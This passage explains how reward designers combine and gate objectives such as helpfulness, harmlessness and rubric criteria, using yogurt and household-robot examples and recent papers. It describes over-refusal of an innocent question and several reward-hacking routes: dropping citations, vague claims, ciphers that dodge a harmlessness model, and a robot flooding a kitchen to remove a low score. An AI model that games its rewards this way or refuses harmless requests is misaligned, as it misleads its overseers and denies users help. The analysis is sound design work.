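Averaging failed to protect the vase under inverse reward design because positive and negative values cancelled out. It works in CoinRun because the candidates reward collecting the coin or reaching the end of the level, and an agent can do both.

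The same method would not have prevented the yogurt refusals. Suppose an AI notices that refusing and avoiding harm no longer coincide, and treats each as a candidate for what the harmlessness score should measure. Refusing the yogurt question satisfies both candidates, so it averages 1. Answering it avoids harm but isn't a refusal, so it averages ½. The prudent choice is therefore to refuse, unless the helpfulness score makes up the difference. Armstrong says in the AXRP interview that how well concept extrapolation works is far more an experimental question than a theoretical one. In this case, a single human judgement that the answer was better than the refusal would rule out refusing as the thing to measure.

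## Limiting each objective to the cases it was written for

The harmlessness model that rewarded refusing a question about yogurt worked well enough on dangerous requests. A designer who can't retrain it can still stop counting its score on innocent questions. Suppose someone asks a harmless question, and two reward models score an answer and a refusal:

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum |
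|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Refusal | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The sum prefers the refusal. If the designer switches off the harmlessness score for harmless prompts, the answer wins by 0.8 to 0.1.

This switch is a simple gate. In a gated sum, each component's weight depends on the case, c:

$$U(x) = \sum_i g_i(c)\, u_i(x)$$

A fixed harmlessness weight of zero would also favour the answer here, but it would favour answering dangerous requests too. A moderate fixed weight may not work either. For a subtly dangerous request, an answer might get 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.1 for harmlessness, while a refusal again gets 0.1 and 0.9. If helpfulness has a weight of 1, the refusal wins only when the harmlessness weight is above 0.875, but the answer to the harmless question wins only when that weight is below about 0.64. A gate can set the harmlessness weight to 1 for the dangerous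 request and 0 for the harmless question.

Within a single case, though, a closed gate has the same effect as a zero weight, because every response gets nothing from that component. Gating therefore makes the component indifferent only in certain cases. It removes a bad score but doesn't replace it with a good one. When a burst pipe floods the household's kitchen, a gate can switch off the cleaning objective, whose designer never scored a flooded floor. The robot then maximises meal quality alone and cooks dinner despite the flood. A gate also can't protect the vase, since neither objective has a term for the vase that the gate could switch on.

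### Learned gates

Writing the gates by hand is laborious when there are many components. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) trained a gate instead, for the reward model ArmoRM. They first trained a language model to predict 19 ratings of a response, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. They then froze it and trained a small network on pairs of responses in which one was marked as preferred. This network reads only the prompt and produces 19 nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

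Most of the 19 ratings went up with response length. Since the weights can't be negative, the gate had no good way to cancel this, so Wang and colleagues subtracted a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others. They chose each multiple so that the adjusted rating had zero correlation with verbosity on one reference dataset. The correlation could return on responses unlike those in that dataset.

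ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two responses, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. The gains were largest on difficult chat comparisons (from 65.1 to 76.8) and on reasoning (from 86.4 to 97.3), while the score on easier chat fell from 99.4 to 96.9. It is hard to say how much of the overall improvement came from the gate, because ArmoRM also had the extra ratings and the length correction, and the comparison doesn't include a model that uses the same 19 ratings with fixed weights.

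The gate's weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so the gate can reduce a component's influence but never remove it entirely. The weights depend on the prompt, which includes earlier turns of the conversation. Two responses to the same prompt therefore get the same weights, but a model's earlier replies can affect the weights on its later ones.

A gated reward is also harder to inspect. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for examining reward models, uses ArmoRM as a stress test because the weights on ArmoRM's 19 ratings change with every prompt. For some analyses, the library instead uses a plain average of the ratings as an approximation.

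Later work has kept the idea of weights that depend on the prompt. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 method, Preference Orchestrator, that predicts a set of weights for each one. They object that a single prediction covers only one trade-off, so it can't serve users who want different trade-offs on the same question. (Yuan and colleagues also call parts of their adaptive weighting "gates", but those respond to how training is going, not to whether a reward applies.)

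### Constraints in place of weights

In a sum, a gain on one component can make up for a loss on any other. A constraint prevents this for the components that matter most. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) applies such a constraint to rubrics, which are checklists of criteria for judging a response, some of them essential. The reward is a weighted sum of all the scores, but it drops to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if at least two of them score between 0.5 and 1. Oddly, a response that scores 0.9 on two essential criteria gets no reward, while one that scores 0.5 and 1 keeps its weighted sum.

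A constraint like this would help with the tidy wrong answers in Yuan and colleagues' mathematics experiment. If correctness is required, a correct but untidy answer gets a reward of 1 and the tidy wrong ones get 0, so training favours the correct one. But if every answer in a group is wrong, they all get 0 and the model learns nothing from that group.

Turning a component into a constraint doesn't help when the component is wrong outside its scope. Suppose the designer maximises helpfulness subject to a minimum harmlessness score, and an answer to a harmless question scores −0.2 while an answer to a subtly dangerous request scores 0.1. Any minimum low enough to allow the first answer, which should pass, also allows the second, which should fail. A constraint can even make such an error worse, because no amount of helpfulness can then make up for a harmlessness score that is wrongly low.

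### A missing score still counts for something

Many rubrics include criteria that apply to some responses and not others. Suppose two answers both score 0.8 for clarity. One also has citations, which score 0.7, and the other has none, so there are no citations to score. Leaving out the inapplicable criterion sounds neutral, but its effect depends on how the designer combines the rest:

| Treatment of the missing score | Answer without citations | Answer with citations |
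|---|---|---|
| Leave it out and average the rest | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Leave it out and add up the rest | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Count it as 1 and average | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| Count it as 0 and average | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Every way of handling a criterion that doesn't apply amounts to giving it a score. Leaving it out of an average has the same effect as giving it the average of the others, here 0.8. Adding citations then raises the average only if they score higher than that, which discourages a model from adding decent ones that would score lower. Leaving the criterion out of a sum has the same effect as giving it zero, which rewards a model for adding even poor citations that score 0.1.

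*LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for legal research reports in Chinese, gives a full trust score of 1.0 to a report that cites no law or case, because the score measures only how reliable the citations are. Separate measures cover how much a report cites. This scoring is reasonable when a reader sees all the measures together, but a model trained on the trust score alone would learn to cite nothing.

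The incentive to leave citations out disappears if the gate depends only on the prompt. If a question calls for citations, the judge scores both answers on them and gives zero to the one without any, so the answer with citations wins 0.75 to 0.4. If the question doesn't call for them, the judge ignores citations in both, and the two answers tie at 0.8.

The same problem can arise in the household. Suppose the merged score is the average of the objectives that apply, and the cleaning objective doesn't apply to a flooded kitchen. A robot that scores 9 for the meal and 3 for the floor averages 6. By flooding the kitchen, it can remove the floor score and raise its average to 9. It gains nothing from this if the gate depends on whether the kitchen was flooded when the robot started work.

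Some recent rubric rewards have this structure. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each prompt has its own list of weighted criteria, so every response to it is scored on the same ones. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains agents to act safely, weights each dimension of its rubric from 0 to 3 depending on the type of task. All benign tasks share one set of weights. A weight of zero removes a dimension from both the total and the divisor, so it doesn't affect the agent's score.

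A judge must also distinguish a criterion that doesn't apply from one that the response failed to address. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) divides 100 points equally among the applicable criteria in each dimension. In one example, a response met one of seven criteria, partly met three and omitted three, so it scored 35.7 points. If the judge had treated the three omissions as inapplicable, the same response would have scored 62.5.

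A sensible rule is to drop a criterion only for reasons the model can't influence. *Dr.Credit* (2026), which trains research agents, gives zero to a citation whose structure makes it impossible to score, because the agent wrote it, but excludes a claim from the average if the judge fails for technical reasons. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) similarly leaves out a criterion that has no valid score, but keeps a valid score of zero.

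*DR Tulu* (2025) scores each claim in a research report separately. If a claim has no citation, a judge model decides whether it needed one, and the claim gets full marks if it didn't and zero if it did. A separate part of the reward is zero when the report cites nothing. Scoring claims this way is fairer to reports that state the obvious, but the gate again depends on the response, so a model might raise its score by making claims too vague to need a source.

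A response can do nothing and still meet criteria that forbid something. In *Eat Your Precision* (2026), the judge labels each criterion as requiring something to be present or absent, and an absence criterion is met if nothing in the response violates it. Suppose a medical rubric has three equally weighted criteria: the answer recommends seeing a doctor, doesn't name a wrong dose, and doesn't invent a source. A blank answer meets the last two and scores 0.67.

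*MetaRubric* (2026) removes this free credit with a reference value bₖ for each criterion, which is 0 if the criterion asks for something and 1 if it forbids something. A criterion with weight wₖ and fulfilment ρₖ then contributes

$$w_k(\rho_k - b_k)$$

Recommending a doctor adds a point. Giving a wrong dose loses a point, but avoiding one adds nothing. A blank answer scores zero, and an answer that meets all three criteria still gets the top score of 1 after normalisation.

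None of this helps with qualities that no criterion mentions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a model before and after training on rubrics. Strong judge models preferred the trained version when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers could satisfy the listed criteria while becoming less precise, less relevant or more long-winded. Better checking of the criteria reduced the preference for the original model but did not remove it.

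### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

Instead of relying on a separate gate, a component could abstain, returning no score when a case is too unlike its training data. This avoids treating a network's guess about an unfamiliar response as a judgement, but the merged objective still needs a way to handle the missing score. If the designer adds up the remaining scores whenever the harmlessness model abstains, the model answers the yogurt question, as it should, but it also answers a new type of dangerous request.

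Letting a reward model abstain based on the response also gives the model being trained a way to avoid penalties. For example, a harmful answer might score −0.9 for harmlessness in plain English, while the harmlessness model abstains on the same answer in an obscure cipher. If the scores are added and an abstention contributes nothing, switching to the cipher raises the total by 0.9. Counting an abstention as a very low score would remove this incentive, but it would also penalize good answers for being unusual. It is safer to refer the response to a person or a different reward model than to give the abstention any score.

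Detecting unfamiliar cases isn't straightforward either. A question about yogurt may use only common words, so a model trained on thousands of ordinary conversations may not flag it as unfamiliar.

### The gate's own scope

A gate that separates harmless prompts from dangerous ones needs examples of both, and someone has to choose them. The gate extrapolates on prompts unlike any of these examples, just as a reward model does. Adding a second gate to determine when the first one applies doesn't solve this problem, since the second gate also has to extrapolate from chosen examples.

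Gates can still be useful because it is often easier to tell that a question concerns yogurt than to score every possible answer to it. Training also puts less pressure on a gate that reads only the current prompt, since the model can change its response but not the prompt.

A gate can cause errors if it sets an intermediate weight when its estimate of danger is uncertain. Suppose it gives harmlessness a weight of 0.75. On the harmless question, the refusal then outscores the answer by 0.775 to 0.65. On the subtly dangerous request, the answer outscores the refusal by 0.875 to 0.775. Both results are wrong, although a weight of 0 would have been right for the harmless question and a weight of 1 for the dangerous request.

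The chain of gates has to end in a default. If harmlessness counts whenever the gate's result is uncertain, the system will refuse some innocent questions of an unfamiliar kind. If it doesn't count, the system will answer some dangerous ones. How serious each error is depends on the use, and a designer who doesn't want to settle that in advance can have the system request guidance.

### Asking what may change

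A robot that asked about everything it might alter would exhaust its users. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) shows how an agent can choose a few good questions instead. The agent sorts the features of its environment into free features, which it may change; locked features, which it may not; and unknown features, which it treats as locked until told otherwise.

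The agent then discards questions that couldn't matter. It finds the best plan assuming it may change every unknown feature, and notes which of those features the plan changes. It locks those features in various combinations, finds the best remaining plan each time, and adds any new features that these plans change. If none of the plans would move a box, the agent doesn't need to ask about it.

Suppose the agent may ask once, about k features. Let u(q, c) be the score of the best plan it may use after asking about the set of features q, if c is the set the user would really allow it to change. The maximum regret of asking about q is

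$$MR(q) = \max_{q',\,c}\,\big[u(q', c) - u(q, c)\big]$$

where q′ is any other set of k features. This is the most the agent could lose by asking about q instead of something else, and it picks the question for which that loss is smallest.

Suppose the household robot may ask about one feature. The plans Careful and Fast both use up the soap. Another plan, Steam, cooks and then steam-cleans the floor, which leaves the wallpaper damp.

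| Plan | Score | Unknown features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | none |
| Steam | 12 | wallpaper |
| Careful | 14 | soap |
| Fast | 16 | soap and vase |

With no answers, the robot can only wait. If it asks about the soap, the worst case is that the household wants to keep the soap but wouldn't have minded damp wallpaper. The robot then scores 3 when it could have scored 12, a regret of 9. Asking about the wallpaper risks a regret of 11, because the household might have let it use the soap. Asking about the vase also risks 11, since Fast needs the soap as well. The robot therefore asks about the soap and, if it gets permission, carries out Careful. Asking about the vase later could add at most 2 points.

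*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) traces the minimax-regret rule to Savage, who suggested it without endorsing it. The rule is attractive because it limits the possible loss without requiring probabilities. Under inverse reward design, a similar rule led the robot to choose Fast and break the vase. Minimax regret is safer here because the robot uses it only to choose which question to ask. The robot's plan must still leave every locked or unknown feature alone.

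Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials on a six-by-six grid with ten carpets, any of which the user might want to keep clean. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, in much less time. A faster, greedy method often did as well when the agent could ask about only one or two carpets. It fell behind as that number grew, but the choice of which carpets to ask about hardly mattered once the agent could ask about nearly all of them. The original method's advantage over the greedy one was greatest when the agent could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

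If the robot has listed the right features, approximations in this search can lead it to ask an unnecessary question but can't make it unsafe. The method assumes a complete model of the environment. A vase missing from that model doesn't count as an unknown feature, so the robot neither locks it nor asks about it. In a realistic model, treating every unknown feature as locked could also rule out every useful plan. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh address the case where no plan is known to be safe. They aim to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, by asking about as few features as possible.

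The answers also can't express trade-offs. A household can say that the vase is locked or free, but not that breaking it would be worth 3 points of cleaning. Some permissions are conditional. For example, Zhang and colleagues consider a door that the agent may open if it closes it again before finishing. Adding such permissions multiplies the possible questions.

### Gaps that custom fills

A person hired to clean the floor wouldn't ask about the soap or the vase, because custom supplies the terms missing from the instruction, as it does in the contract for peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose that AI researchers try to build systems that can connect an instruction with such terms, as people do.

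The household robot would then start with most features already sorted. Using soap to clean is normally fine and breaking a vase isn't, so the robot could save its questions for things like the damp wallpaper. Custom can also supply a value for something that neither objective mentions, which a gate can't do. If custom establishes that a cleaner shouldn't break a vase to save time, the robot has a reason to prefer Careful even though Fast has the better merged score.

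The robot would have to learn these customs, and a learned norm has a limited scope, just as a reward model does. Some families wear shoes on their carpets, and others would be appalled. A human cleaner who guesses wrong sees the family's reaction and adjusts, and a contractor may have to answer to a court. A robot needs some equivalent, such as a way for the household to object and a reason for the robot to heed the objection.

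Customs also developed around what people can do. No family has needed a rule against mopping the kitchen two hundred times a day, because no human cleaner would try. A robot that found no such rule would be wrong to conclude that the family doesn't mind.
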